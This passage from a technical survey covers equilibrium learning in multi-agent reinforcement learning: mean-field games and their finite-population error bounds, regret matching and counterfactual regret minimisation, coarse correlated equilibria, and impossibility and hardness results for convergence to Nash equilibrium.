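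Some of the applications that motivate decoupling fit it imperfectly. Households that charge batteries and affect one another only through the electricity price are a good match. In the radio simulation, a collision only lowers the reward, but on a real channel it can leave a packet in the queue, so one user's action changes another's state. The simulated robots can occupy the same cell, which real robots cannot.

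Decoupling also removes much of what makes hidden information strategically interesting. During an episode, nothing an agent observes depends on what the others do, so it can't read a bluff, respond to a signal or punish a broken agreement. Poker therefore violates the assumption, as does any market in which traders watch one another's orders. A market with very many similar traders may still suit mean-field methods, which rely on the traders being interchangeable.

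## Does a very large population make the problem easier?

Most methods for finding equilibria need more computation with every extra agent. Mean-field methods instead benefit from a large population, because they solve the game for an infinite population and use the solution to approximate a large finite one. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, developed the idea in the mid-2000s.

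The approach requires agents to be interchangeable, meaning that they all face the same rules and each is affected only by the proportion of others in each state, not by which ones they are. In a population of a million, one agent can shift these proportions by at most a millionth, so it can treat them as fixed. This leaves a single-agent problem and a consistency condition, which is that the proportions must be those that would result if every agent solved that problem.

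### One agent and the crowd

Write N for the number of agents and μₜ(s) for the share of the population in state s at step t. Let V(μ, π) be the expected return of one agent that follows policy π while the population follows the path μ = (μ₀, μ₁, …). If agents see their own states, a mean-field equilibrium is a pair (π, μ) that satisfies two conditions:

- Optimality: V(μ, π) ≥ V(μ, π′) for every policy π′.
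- Consistency: μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ over s and a of μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ) at every step t.

Let Ψ(μ) be the set of best policies against μ, and Λ(π) the path that the population takes if everyone follows π. The two conditions then become π ∈ Ψ(μ) and μ = Λ(π), so an equilibrium is a fixed point of a loop from population to policy and back. The simplest algorithm goes round this loop:

1. Guess a population path μ.
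2. Find a best policy π against it, for example by single-agent reinforcement learning.
3. Work out the path Λ(π) that results if everyone adopts π.
4. Use that path as the next guess.

None of these steps involves joint actions, so the cost does not depend on N. However, the loop need not settle down.

### Two routes to work

Suppose N drivers choose between a highway and a back road. The back road always takes 25 minutes. The highway takes 5 + 40x minutes, where x is the share of drivers on it. The two routes take equally long when x = 1/2, which is the only mean-field equilibrium.

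The simple algorithm does not reach the equilibrium. If the first guess is an empty highway, everyone's best response is to take it, and the trip takes 45 minutes. The best response to a full highway is the back road, so the highway is empty again. One remedy is fictitious play, in which drivers respond to the average of all earlier rounds. The swings then shrink, and the average share of drivers on the highway settles at one half. Another remedy is to shift the policy only slightly in each round.

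With finitely many drivers, "take the highway with probability 1/2" is not quite an equilibrium policy. A driver who takes the highway adds to its traffic, so the expected share of drivers on it is 1/2 + 1/(2N) and the trip takes 25 + 20/N minutes on average. Always taking the back road would save a driver 10/N minutes a day compared with mixing. If all drivers use the same policy, the exact equilibrium probability of taking the highway is (N − 2)/(2(N − 1)), which is 0.444 for ten drivers and 0.495 for a hundred.

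The error from ignoring one's own effect therefore shrinks like 1/N. A second error shrinks more slowly, because the share of drivers on the highway varies from day to day and typically differs from one half by about 1/(2√N). With the formula above, the delays on busy days and the savings on quiet days cancel out, but they don't if the highway has a bottleneck. Suppose the highway takes 20 + 10x minutes up to x = 1/2, and each further percentage point of traffic adds 0.7 minutes. The mean-field equilibrium is still x = 1/2, but a busy day now adds more time than a quiet day saves. The table shows how much a driver can gain by always taking the back road while everyone else chooses each road with probability one half.

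| Drivers | Steady slowdown | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 seconds | 171 seconds |
| 100 | 6 seconds | 42 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.06 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

Having a hundred times as many drivers reduces the gain by a factor of a hundred with the steady slowdown, but only by a factor of about eleven with the bottleneck.

### Where the 1/√N rate comes from

The general argument follows the same lines. If N agents each end up in some state independently, the variance of the share in that state is at most 1/(4N), so its typical error is at most 1/(2√N). Opinion polls have margins of error of this form for the same reason. Suppose also that rewards and transition probabilities change at most in proportion to changes in the population. Then an agent's expected return in the N-agent game differs from its mean-field return by at most some e of order 1/√N, whether the agent follows the equilibrium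 policy π or deviates to π′. Its gain from deviating is therefore at most

[V(μ, π′) + e] − [V(μ, π) − e] ≤ 2e,

because π is optimal against μ.

Over several steps, agents stop being independent, since they all react to the same random imbalance. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, track how this affects the error. Let L measure how much one step can magnify a difference between two populations. Over a horizon of H steps, the gain from deviating is at most a constant times

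H²(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) / √N.

If L is 1, this is H³/√N. With ten steps, a million agents and rewards between 0 and 1, it equals 1, compared with a maximum return of 10. If L is 2, it is about 102, which exceeds the maximum return and so guarantees nothing.

### When agents don't see their own states

In a finite POMG, an agent needs beliefs about the other agents' histories as well as the hidden state. An infinite population removes the need to track those histories. *Approximate Nash Equilibria in Partially Observed Stochastic Games with Mean-Field Interactions* (Saldi, Başar and Raginsky, 2017) studies agents that receive only noisy observations of their own states, with an infinite horizon and discounted costs. In the limit, individual randomness averages out and the population follows a predictable path. Each agent can take that path as given and needs only a belief about its own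 state, so its problem becomes an ordinary POMDP.

Saldi and colleagues treat the belief as the state of a fully observed problem, which lets them use dynamic programming. They then apply a fixed-point theorem to the loop between policy and population to prove that a mean-field equilibrium exists under mild conditions, mainly that costs, transitions and observations vary continuously. They also prove that for every ε > 0 there is a number N(ε) such that, in any game with at least N(ε) agents, the equilibrium policy forms an ε-Nash equilibrium if everyone adopts it. The theorem gives no formula for N(ε), so it does not establish how many agents are needed for a given ε.

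This second result needs further assumptions. The equilibrium policy must be deterministic and vary continuously with what the agent has observed. Observations may depend only on the agent's own state, so the result doesn't cover a trader who watches a price set by everyone's orders. The model also has no common shocks, meaning random events that affect all agents at once. With a hidden recession, for example, the population's path would be random, and agents would have to infer it from what they saw. The theorem also does not make the single-agent problem easy, since planning in a POMDP is intractable in general.

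### Learning from the neighbours in view

Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Observable Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, study a different kind of partial observation, in which each agent sees only some of the others. They start from mean-field Q-learning, a method by Yang and colleagues that estimates Q(s, a, ā), the value of action a in state s when the other agents' average action is ā. An agent can easily compute that average only if it can see all the others.

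In the new version, each agent keeps a Dirichlet probability distribution over the mix of actions in the population. The distribution starts with some imaginary observations of each action and adds the real ones. For example, an agent that starts with one attack and one retreat, and then sees six attacks and one retreat, expects 7/9 of the population to attack. The agent draws a few samples from the distribution and uses their average as ā. The randomness also encourages exploration. In a variant for worlds where distant agents are harder to see, the agent knows how visibility falls with distance and also estimates how far away the other agents tend to be.

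Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues prove that the learned values stay within 2D of the values at a Nash equilibrium, and conclude that the agents stay very close to equilibrium. The bound doesn't support this conclusion. One part of D shrinks as the agent draws more samples, but the other is a constant at least as large as the biggest difference in value between any two actions. An error of that size could make the worst action look like the best. The proof also assumes that every stage of the game has an equilibrium that is either a common optimum or a saddle point.

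The experiments used three simulated games. In the first, two teams of 25 fought, and each agent saw on average only six to eight of the 50 agents. The second had teams of 50 and food to collect, and the third had 20 predators hunting 40 prey. Teams trained with the new method won more than half of their 1,000 games against each alternative in the two battle games, and also won more often in the predator game. Ordinary mean-field Q-learning sometimes lost to agents that ignored the population, so using a poor estimate of the population can give worse results than using none. The experiments measured only rewards and wins, not distance from equilibrium.

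### When small imbalances grow

The factor L^H in the error bound reflects growth that can actually occur. Yardim and colleagues construct a game with six states and two actions in which agents start on the left or the right with equal probability, and the dynamics enlarge any majority. In an infinite population, the split stays exactly even. With N agents, chance produces an initial imbalance of about 1/√N, which grows roughly fivefold every two steps. For a million agents, an imbalance of one in a thousand becomes a large majority within about ten steps.

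After that, the mean-field policy responds to a population that no longer exists. Each agent could gain an amount proportional to the horizon H by deviating, unless N is at least of order 2^H, which for 50 steps is about 10^15 agents. Yardim and colleagues also note that under another simple policy in the same finite game, an agent gains on average only about (log N)/H per step by deviating. The finite game's equilibrium is therefore not hard to approximate in this case, but solving the infinite game is the wrong way to do it.

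With an infinite horizon, the approximation can get worse as agents become more patient. In some games with future rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, the error shrinks no faster than N^(−log₂(1/γ)). At γ = 0.99 the exponent is −0.0145, so halving the error could take about 6 × 10^20 times as many agents. Bank runs and fashions, where people follow the majority, seem more likely than traffic to behave like this.

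If the population affects only rewards, and not how agents move between states, L is at most 1 and this problem disappears, but finding a mean-field equilibrium can still be hard. Yardim and colleagues prove that it is PPAD-complete even for two-step games of this kind. One of their proofs encodes a two-player game in the population. Half of the agents start in the role of player 1 and half in the role of player 2. In the first step, each agent picks one of its role's actions. In the second, it receives the average payoff of that action against the choices of the other half. The shares of each half choosing each action correspond to the two players' mixed strategies, so a mean-field equilibrium gives a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Finding a mean-field equilibrium is therefore at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game.

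### Conditions that restore convergence

Researchers usually restore convergence with one of two conditions. The first is monotonicity, which roughly means that crowding makes a choice less attractive. With μ now the shares of the population in each combination of state and action, the condition is

Σ over s and a of [R(s, a, μ) − R(s, a, μ′)] · [μ(s, a) − μ′(s, a)] < 0

for any two different populations μ and μ′, where R is the reward. In the example with the steady slowdown, the sum is −40(x − x′)², so the condition holds. It fails when agents want to be where the others are. In a population version of the rescuers' game, "everyone left" and "everyone right" would both be equilibria, and a larger population would not help the agents to choose between them.

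Fictitious play converges when the game is monotone and the population does not affect transitions. So does mirror descent, which takes small steps towards better actions. The original proofs cover idealised versions that run in continuous time. For agents with noisy observations, Saldi and colleagues use a similar condition to prove that the game has only one mean-field equilibrium, provided that each belief has a single best action, but they don't give an algorithm for finding it.

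The second condition is contraction, meaning that each trip round the loop must bring any two guesses closer together. Best responses usually jump when the guess changes slightly, so researchers smooth them with an entropy bonus, whose weight is called the temperature. In the traffic example with the steady slowdown, the loop is a contraction if the temperature is above 10 minutes. At a temperature of 12 minutes, a driver has a 27% chance of taking a route that is 12 minutes slower.

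This much randomness can move the equilibrium. If the back road took 35 minutes, 75% of drivers would use the highway in the true equilibrium, but only 61% would in the smoothed one. More computing does not remove this bias. Yardim and colleagues point out that the guarantees based on contraction all require heavy smoothing, and that some also assume that the population's starting state eventually stops affecting its later state under every policy.

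### Agents that are only roughly alike

Real drivers differ in how they value time, and real traders differ in wealth. Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure such differences with two numbers. They average the rules over all agents and all ways of swapping them, which gives a mean-field game for a typical agent. Then α is the most by which any agent's transition probabilities differ from the average, and β is the same for rewards. If everyone adopts the equilibrium policy of the averaged game, no agent can gain more than a constant times

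H²G/√N + αH²G + βH, with G = 1 + L + … + L^(H−1).

Only the first term shrinks as the population grows. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the last term alone is a tenth of the maximum return, however many agents there are. The approach also requires each agent's influence on the others to be of order 1/N. An economy with a central bank or a dominant firm does not meet this condition.

Yardim and He also give a learning algorithm that works directly in the N-agent game, without a model of the mean-field game. All agents play the same policy. The algorithm estimates the value of each action from their experience, makes the better actions slightly more likely, and repeats. In monotone games it needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of N. The algorithm also uses an entropy bonus with weight τ, which adds τ to the error, while the differences between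 agents add (α + β)/τ. The best choice of τ makes the total proportional to √(α + β), so very small differences can still matter.

They tested the algorithm on rock-paper-scissors with 2,000 agents and on a model of an epidemic with 1,000 agents who decide whether to isolate. In both, β was about 0.1. With a shared policy, the gain from deviating quickly became low, while agents that each learned their own policy struggled to converge. This gain is more direct evidence than a win rate, but it was measured only for policies that use the agent's current state and the step number. An agent with memory could sometimes work out from its own history which way the population was leaning, and so gain more. A third test, with 1,000 taxis, measured only average rewards. The shared policy earned more than separate policies did and took less than a twentieth of the computing time.

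### A coordinator that sees a sample

A fleet dispatcher may be able to contact only a few robots at a time. Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, model this with one global agent and N identical local agents that share a single reward. At each step, the global agent sees its own state and those of k randomly chosen local agents. Each local agent sees only its own state and the global agent's.

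The algorithm first fixes the local policy and trains the global agent in an environment with only k local agents. It then fixes the global policy and trains the local one, and continues alternating. It keeps a new policy only if the estimated common return rises by more than a set margin, and it stops when neither side can improve by that much. Because the two sides share a reward, the process cannot cycle.

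The result is an approximate equilibrium whose error is of order 1/√k, ignoring logarithmic factors. The error depends on the sample size k, not on the size of the population. However, the constants are so large that, with a discount factor of 0.9, the error bound exceeds the highest possible return unless k is above 40,000. The guarantee also covers only deviations to policies without memory.

### Content with a mistaken estimate

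Most mean-field algorithms train one representative agent and give its policy to all the others. Agents that learn separately will observe different things and learn different policies. In *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022) study which policies such agents reach if each runs ordinary single-agent learning and treats its latest observation as the full state of the world.

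They show that if all agents hold their policies fixed for long enough, try every action sometimes, and keep visiting every state, each agent's value estimates converge. However, the estimates generally converge to the values of an imaginary MDP whose states are the agent's observations. This MDP differs from the agent's actual environment, and its transition probabilities and rewards can even depend on the agent's own policy.

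Write V̂ᵢ(y) for the value that agent i ends up assigning to its current policy after observation y, and Q̂ᵢ(y, a) for the value it assigns to action a. The agents are in a subjective ε-equilibrium if

V̂ᵢ(y) ≥ max over a of Q̂ᵢ(y, a) − ε for every agent i and every observation y.

Each agent's strategy is then the best available by its own estimates, though it may be able to do much better. Suppose the highway takes 20 and 40 minutes on alternate days, the back road always takes 31, and a driver's learning program ignores which day it is. The program estimates 30 minutes for the highway and chooses it every day. A driver who remembered yesterday could take the highway only on its fast days and average 25.5 minutes. The first driver misjudges a choice that comes up every morning, so this is not a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players are wrong only about situations that don't arise.

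Yongacoglu and colleagues give an algorithm in which agents keep a policy while they are content with it and may try others when they are not. They prove that it leads to a subjective equilibrium when each agent sees its own state and the distribution of the population. A true equilibrium exists in that setting for any number of agents, and no agent could gain by deviating from it, even by using memory. But the algorithm may stop at a subjective equilibrium that is not a true one. The distribution shows how many agents are in each state but not which ones, so when the other agents' policies differ from one another, an agent's history can contain useful information that its estimates ignore.

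When agents see only their own states, it is not known in general whether a subjective equilibrium exists. Yongacoglu and colleagues propose the concept as a prediction of where independent learners will stop, not as an approximation to Nash equilibrium, because an agent can check from its own experience whether it is satisfied with its policy, but not whether that policy is a best response.

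## Do learning agents move towards a Nash equilibrium at all?

Independent learners in a large population may settle on policies that only look optimal to them. Many learning rules never settle, even in a game with two players, two actions and no hidden information. How much this failure to settle matters depends on whether one wants the final policies of a training run or their average over time.

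### Matching pennies by hand

Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both show heads with probability 1/2. Let x be the amount by which player 1's probability of heads exceeds 1/2, and y the same for player 2. Player 1's expected return is 4xy and player 2's is −4xy. If both follow the gradient of their own return with a step size of 1/8, each round replaces x with x + y/2 and y with y − x/2.

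| Round | Player 1's probability of heads | Player 2's probability of heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.400 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.456 | 0.350 | 0.194 |
| 7 | 0.283 | 0.523 | 0.240 |
| 10 | 0.477 | 0.804 | 0.327 |
| 14 | 0.967 | 0.402 | 0.565 |
| Average of rounds 0 to 13 | 0.514 | 0.552 | 0.066 |

Player 1 starts with too many heads, so player 2 shifts towards tails. Player 1 follows in order to match, and player 2 then turns back to heads. After 14 rounds they have gone just over once around the equilibrium and are nearly five times as far from it as at the start. The reason is that

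(x + y/2)² + (y − x/2)² = 1.25 (x² + y²),

so the squared distance grows by a quarter every round. Smaller steps make it grow more slowly, but no step size makes it shrink.

The average behaves much better. Since y changes by −x/2 each round, the values of x over T rounds add up to 2(y₀ − y_T). This sum can't exceed 2, so the average of x is at most 2/T, and a similar argument works for y. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) proves the continuous-time version of this result for a wide family of learning rules in two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action.

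The argument for the average assumes that the probabilities stay strictly between 0 and 1, but player 2's probability of heads reaches 0 two rounds after the table ends. Multiplicative weights, a standard alternative, avoids the boundary by multiplying each action's probability by an exponential of its payoff and then rescaling, but play still spirals outward. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that two players who see only each other's sampled actions end up playing effectively pure strategies almost all the time, although the equilibrium may require an even mix.

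The problem also occurs outside zero-sum games. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) reviews proofs that equilibria in which some player randomises are unstable in effectively all games under a broad family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights. This matters a great deal for games like poker, which require randomising.

A developer who keeps only the last network from a training run gets one point on the spiral rather than the average. To recover the average, the developer must either store many past networks and draw one at random for each episode, or train another network to imitate the mixture. Regularised methods, which penalise straying from a reference policy, can instead stop the cycling.

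### When even the average cycles

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each player chooses a best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these frequencies converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

In 1964, Lloyd Shapley published a game with mixed interests in which learning agents don't move towards a Nash equilibrium. In a common version, Row and Column each choose 1, 2 or 3. Row earns 1 for matching Column. Column earns 1 for choosing the number after Row's, where 1 follows 3. All other payoffs are zero. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3 and earn 1/3 on average.

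Suppose both players start with 1 and switch only when another action is strictly better. They play (1, 1) once, (1, 2) twice, (2, 2) 4 times, (2, 3) 7 times, (3, 3) 12 times, (3, 1) 19 times and then (1, 1) again 29 times. The runs get longer because new play has to outweigh a longer history before either player switches. Eventually, each run is about 1.47 times as long as the previous one, and each cycle through the six pairs takes about ten times as long as the last. The share of rounds in which Row has chosen 1 keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

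In every round, exactly one player gets a payoff of 1, so in the long run each averages between 0.41 and 0.59, which is more than they would get at the equilibrium.

### Regret matching

A player's regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned by always playing that action if the opponents had played the same moves. In regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret. If no action has positive regret, the player can choose at random.

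Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors opens with rock and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. The player next chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If it plays scissors and loses to rock, the total regrets become 1, 3 and 2, and the new probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

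A short calculation shows why regret stays small. Write R⁺(a) for the positive part of action a's regret, and r(a) for the amount that one round adds to it, which is a's payoff minus the expected payoff of the current policy. Because the policy is proportional to R⁺,

Σₐ R⁺(a) r(a) = 0.

The sum of the squares of R⁺(a) can therefore grow by at most Σₐ r(a)² in a round. With A actions and payoffs that span a range of Δ, the sum of squares is at most TAΔ² after T rounds, so no action's regret exceeds Δ√(AT). The average regret per round is at most Δ√(A/T), which shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the opponents do.

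### Counterfactual regret minimisation

In a game tree, a player could apply regret matching to complete policies, but there are far too many of them. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs a small copy of regret matching at every information set. Each iteration has three steps:

1. For every information set I of agent i and every action a there, compute the counterfactual value v(I, a) = Σₓ ρ₋ᵢ(x) Vᵢ(π | x, a). The sum runs over the nodes x in I. ρ₋ᵢ(x) is the probability that chance and the other players would lead play to x if agent i did everything it could to get there, and Vᵢ(π | x, a) is the expected return after a.
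2. Add v(I, a) − Σ_b π(b | I) v(I, b) to the regret for a at I.
3. Use regret matching to set the next policy at I.

Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker holds the jack against the cautious opponent, and its current policy bets half the time and folds if it checks and then faces a bet. The opponent holds the queen or the king, and each of these deals has probability 1/6. A bet wins 1 against the queen and loses 2 against the king, so its counterfactual value is (1 − 2)/6 = −1/6. A check loses 1 either way, so its value is (−1 − 1)/6 = −1/3. The current policy's value is the average of the two, −1/4, so the regret for betting rises by 1/12 and the regret for checking falls by 1/12. If these are the first regrets recorded, player 1 will always bluff with the jack in the next iteration.

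Zinkevich and colleagues proved that an agent's total regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets. With K information sets, the average regret after T iterations is therefore at most KΔ√(A/T). The computation per iteration grows with the size of the game tree, which is far smaller than the number of deterministic policies but can still be exponential in the size of a POMG.

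The weights ρ₋ᵢ leave out the agent's own probability of reaching I. CFR therefore keeps learning at information sets that the agent avoids, where ordinary policy-gradient updates would shrink. It still learns little at information sets where the opponents' policies never lead, so its policy can still contain empty threats. The average policy, however, weights each iteration's policy at I by the agent's own probability of reaching I in that iteration.

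### What vanishing regret guarantees

Suppose n agents play the policies πᵗ in episodes t = 1, …, T, and nobody's average regret exceeds ε:

(1/T) Σₜ [Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, πᵗ₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵗ)] ≤ ε for every agent i and every policy π′ᵢ.

If a mediator picks one of the T episodes at random and has everyone play their policy from that episode, the inequality implies that no agent can gain more than ε by committing to a fixed policy beforehand. The mixture is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), up to ε. This argument works for any number of agents, whatever their interests.

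In a two-player zero-sum game, we can drop the mediator. Let π̄₁ and π̄₂ be the players' average policies, and V̄₁ and V̄₂ their average returns over the T episodes. Player 1's return from a fixed policy against π̄₂ is the average of its returns against the individual π₂ᵗ, and the same holds for player 2. The regret bounds therefore give

max over π′₁ of V₁(π′₁, π̄₂) ≤ V̄₁ + ε and max over π′₂ of V₂(π̄₁, π′₂) ≤ V̄₂ + ε.

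Adding the two cancels V̄₁ and V̄₂, which sum to zero. NashConv is at most 2ε, and exploitability at most ε.

When players have mixed interests, their payoffs don't cancel. Their average policies may earn less against each other than the players earned during training, because playing the averages independently removes the correlation between the players' policies. With three or more players, the argument fails even before the cancellation step, because a deviating agent's opponents also play their averages independently of one another.

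### How bad can a coarse correlated equilibrium be?

Suppose two players each name a number from 1 to 10 and each earn 1 if the numbers match. Each can also press a button that lowers the presser's payoff by 0.5 and the other player's by 5. Pressing never helps the presser, so nobody presses in any Nash equilibrium. Each player can then earn at least 0.1 on average by naming the number the other is most likely to name, so every Nash equilibrium gives each player at least that much.

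Suppose a mediator draws a number at random and tells both players to name it and press the button. Each earns 1 − 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. A player that commits in advance to naming 7 and never pressing matches only a tenth of the time and still loses 5 when the other player presses, for an average of −4.9. Following the mediator is better, so this is a CCE. Raising the damage from 5 to 5,000 makes the outcome about a thousand times worse, but it remains a CCE.

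A player who heard the number first would name it instead of pressing the button, so this is not a correlated equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán notes that people often say no-regret self-play reaches correlated equilibria when it reaches only coarse correlated equilibria.

Pressing always does worse than naming the same number without pressing, so regret matching and multiplicative weights would both eventually stop pressing and avoid this particular outcome. But vanishing regret alone doesn't rule it out. CCEs can also be better for the players than Nash equilibria. In Shapley's game, playing the six pairs with equal probability is a correlated equilibrium that gives each player an average payoff of 1/2, compared with 1/3 at the Nash equilibrium.

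### Learners who don't know each other's payoffs

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no rule can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium if each player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoff functions. They called such rules uncoupled, and an agent that learns from its own rewards is uncoupled in this sense. The result holds even in games that have only one Nash equilibrium.

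Their argument starts with a player that is already best-responding. In another game, this player has the same payoffs but the others have different ones, and the current profile is the only equilibrium, so the player must keep its strategy. An uncoupled player can't tell the two games apart, so it must keep its strategy in both. This restricts how it can change its strategy so much that the equilibria of some games become unstable.

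The theorem covers smooth, deterministic adjustment in continuous time that depends only on the current mixed strategies. Learning rules that use randomness or memory can avoid its conclusion, but they can be slow. In *How Long to Equilibrium?* (2010), Hart and Mansour counted the bits that players must exchange to reach a Nash equilibrium if each initially knows only their own payoffs. The number can be exponential in the number of players, for both pure and mixed equilibria. Since a round of play reveals only the players' actions, the number of rounds must then be exponential too.

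With 30 players and two actions each, a general payoff function has 2^30, or about a billion, entries per player, and the equilibrium can depend on most of them. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the players lack information about each other's payoffs. They can reach a correlated equilibrium by exchanging only a polynomial number of bits, but a Nash equilibrium can require exponentially many. In 2017, Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein extended this exponential bound to approximate Nash equilibria, even when a small share of the players may be far from best-responding. The bounds need not apply to games with a compact description, such as those with interchangeable agents.

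### A game that no smooth rule can solve

Obstacles to convergence remain even when players know each other's payoffs. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) covers rules that can use everyone's payoffs and unlimited computation. Each rule is a continuous function that maps each strategy profile to the next and leaves Nash equilibria unchanged. A rule converges if some continuous function V decreases along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

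Their counterexample is a game with two players and three actions each, whose equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. A rule that converged in their sense would carry all strategy profiles into a thin tube around this loop. Because the tube has a hole and the space of profiles doesn't, no continuous motion can shrink the space onto the tube, just as a stretched rubber sheet can't shrink to its rim without tearing.

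Most payoff tables do not produce such loops. A nondegenerate game has finitely many separate equilibria, and Milionis and colleagues give a rule that works for any such game, in which play moves directly towards one chosen equilibrium. The rule requires knowing an equilibrium first.

A version of the theorem for ε-Nash equilibria covers a set of games with positive volume, for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. But it requires the learning rule to stop at every ε-Nash equilibrium. Ordinary learners keep moving as long as they can gain something, so this version applies to them less than it seems to. None of the theorems covers rules with random moves.

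The objection that degenerate games are rare is weaker for POMGs, which often have whole families of equilibria, as Kuhn poker and the entry game do. But those families don't have to form loops, and the theorem doesn't show that learning must fail in either game.

### Independent learning over many steps

In a one-shot game, agents that run regret matching separately reach a CCE efficiently. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) shows that no algorithm can do the same in general in games with many steps, even if all the agents run it and can see the state. The result also applies to POMGs, since they include fully observed games as special cases.

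They prove three versions:

- With two players restricted to policies that depend only on the current state, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves vanishing regret, unless PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms.
- With three players, this holds for policies with memory too, unless randomised algorithms can solve PPAD problems in polynomial time.
- With m players and unknown rules, any algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in m. This needs no unproven assumption.

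All three apply even if one central program chooses everyone's policies, as long as the agents randomise independently within each episode. The proof builds a game in which each episode repeats a one-shot game many times. Suppose training produced a short list of policy profiles with low regret. A deviating agent could watch the others' early moves, work out which profile from the list they are using, and respond to it for the rest of the episode. If this deviation gains almost nothing, the agents must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in many of the repetitions. Training would therefore have solved a PPAD-hard problem.

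V-learning and CFR are both consistent with this theorem. V-learning extracts a CCE after training, using a shared random seed, and the theorem implies that the policies it plays during training don't have vanishing regret in general. CFR's running time is polynomial in the size of the game tree. In 2022, Liad Erez and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm with vanishing regret, but that regret covers only deviations to policies without memory. This guarantee is weak in a POMG, where a deviation often needs memory to be profitable.

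### Random search and custom-built dynamics

Randomness helps even agents that know very little approach a Nash equilibrium. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) gives a rule for players who see only their own payoffs and need not know that they have an opponent. A player picks a mixed strategy at random and keeps it for a long time, occasionally trying other actions. If one of those actions does noticeably better, the player draws a new strategy at random; otherwise it keeps the old one. In any finite two-player game, this brings play as close to Nash equilibrium as desired most of the time. A modified rule by Germano and Lugosi converges with probability 1 in general finite games.

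This is closer to search than to learning in the usual sense, because players don't adjust their strategies toward what worked. In matching pennies, about one in 100 random draws puts both players' probabilities within 0.05 of 1/2. With ten players and a single mixed equilibrium, the same accuracy takes about 10 billion draws, and each needs a long period of testing. Hart and Mansour's bound implies that no uncoupled rule can avoid exponential growth in the time to reach equilibrium, as the number of players increases, in every game.

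*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes two families of deterministic dynamics that converge in all nondegenerate games. One is the straight-line rule. The other divides the space of strategy profiles into regions and moves play towards a different equilibrium in each, with smooth transitions between them.

They then ask whether a program could compute a single step of such a rule in polynomial time, even if convergence took exponentially many steps. For the straight-line rule, such a program would imply P = PPAD, because one step gives the direction of a line that contains an equilibrium, and they show how to search a line for equilibria in polynomial time. For the rule with regions, it would imply NP = RP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. This is because the direction at a random point shows whether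 the game has more than one equilibrium, which is NP-hard to determine.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every convergent rule has this problem, but they also show why this will be hard to prove. A convergent rule could behave like an ordinary learning rule at every point that a polynomial-time algorithm checks, so checking those points would not help locate the equilibria. An easily computed rule that always converges may therefore exist, though nobody has found one in more than seventy years.

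### How often does learning fail?

Impossibility theorems need only one bad game. To find out what is typical, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, drew games at random. Two players had 50 actions each, and the payoffs came from a normal distribution. A parameter Γ set the correlation between the players' payoffs, from −1 for a zero-sum game to 0 for unrelated interests. The players used a form of experience-weighted attraction, a model that economists have fitted to people's behaviour in experiments. Each player keeps a score Q(a) for every action and updates it by

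Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + expected payoff of a,

and then plays a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)). A large α means a short memory, and a large β means a strong preference for high scores.

Play settled down when the agents had short memories and nearly zero-sum payoffs, but it cycled or became chaotic when they had long memories and less opposed interests. In chaotic play, tiny differences at the start grow until play becomes unpredictable. In the most complex cases, an action could go from likely to a probability of 10⁻⁷² and back.

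Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the experiment to games with two, three, four and five players, who had 50, 12, 6 and 4 actions each, respectively. They ran each parameter setting from 500 random starting points, for up to 500,000 steps. They counted a run as settled if no probability varied by more than 1% over 10,000 steps, and as chaotic if it neither settled nor repeated itself.

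With each added player, runs failed to settle in a wider range of settings. In two-player zero-sum games, chaos appeared only as memory loss approached zero, but with three or more players it appeared over a range of memory lengths. The share of chaotic runs depends on which values of α and β one includes, so no single percentage can summarize the trend.

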